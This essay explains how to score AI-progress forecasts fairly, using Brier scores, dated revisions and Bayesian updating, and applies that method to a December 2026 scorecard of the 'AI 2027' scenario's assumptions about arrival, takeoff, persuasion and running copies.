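Forecasts can be scored fairly only if the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, compares survey forecasts made at the start of 2025 with the results. Participants expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Averaging the two could make the forecasts look about right, because the errors were in opposite directions.

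Forecasts should also be probabilities, because a story doesn't show how confident its author is in each event. One common measure is the Brier score, in which lower is better:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 4% chance and another gives it 30%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
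|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The confident forecaster usually scores slightly better, but scores much worse on the rare occasions when the event happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

Every revision needs a date, and each forecast should be scored for the period in which it stood. Otherwise, someone who moves to 95% the week before an event looks as good as someone who predicted it two years earlier. Dated records also show whether a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. A forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make it now. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five earlier moves in a row would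 have been about 3%.

The four assumptions need separate scores. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's claims as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The same treatment of *AI 2027* gives a patchy card in December 2026:

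| Assumption | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Most measures somewhat slow, AI's effect on research now ahead | Open until March 2027 |
| Takeoff | None, because full automation hasn't happened | Too early |
| Persuasion | The scenario made no numerical prediction for 2025 or 2026 | Nothing to grade |
| Running copies | Computing power close to the predicted path | On track for chips, open for copies |

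If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its computing power each year, it would reach the scenario's 10 million H100-equivalents around April 2027, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The scenario's claim that 5% of them can run 200,000 excellent AI researchers can't be checked yet because it depends on a model that doesn't exist.

The empty row for persuasion is a weakness in the forecast. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in a scenario he wrote in 2021, but *AI 2027* hardly covers propaganda before mid-2026, so that earlier error doesn't count against it. Because the scenario depends on superhuman persuasion in 2027, it could have included a prediction for 2026, such as the result of a contest between AI and professional canvassers. Redwood Research similarly criticized Anthropic for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 without making intermediate predictions.

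### Why early matches don't confirm the rest

For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027, its forecast depends on AI accelerating its own development, and its authors warned that this part was much less predictable. Good results for the first two years show that the trends continued, but they are little evidence for that feedback, the persuasion or the million copies.

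Someone who expects no intelligence explosion could have extended the same trends. *Second Thoughts* argues that people who expect an explosion and people who don't will make nearly the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that some earlier evidence should distinguish the two views, and the blog softened its wording.

How much a forecast should change depends on the type of evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion in the next few years. Benchmarks then stay on trend, which had a 70% chance if the explosion is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should raise the 20% only to 23%. Suppose instead that AI is found to be speeding up its own development by a factor of 1.7, which had a 30% chance if the explosion is coming and a 3% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should then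 raise the 20% to 71%. One measured acceleration can therefore be stronger evidence than a dozen successful benchmark predictions, provided that the measurement is right.

The rest of the forecast would remain uncertain even if the scenario's next big milestone, the superhuman coder, arrived on time in March 2027. The supplement assumes that it does, and still gives about a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century.
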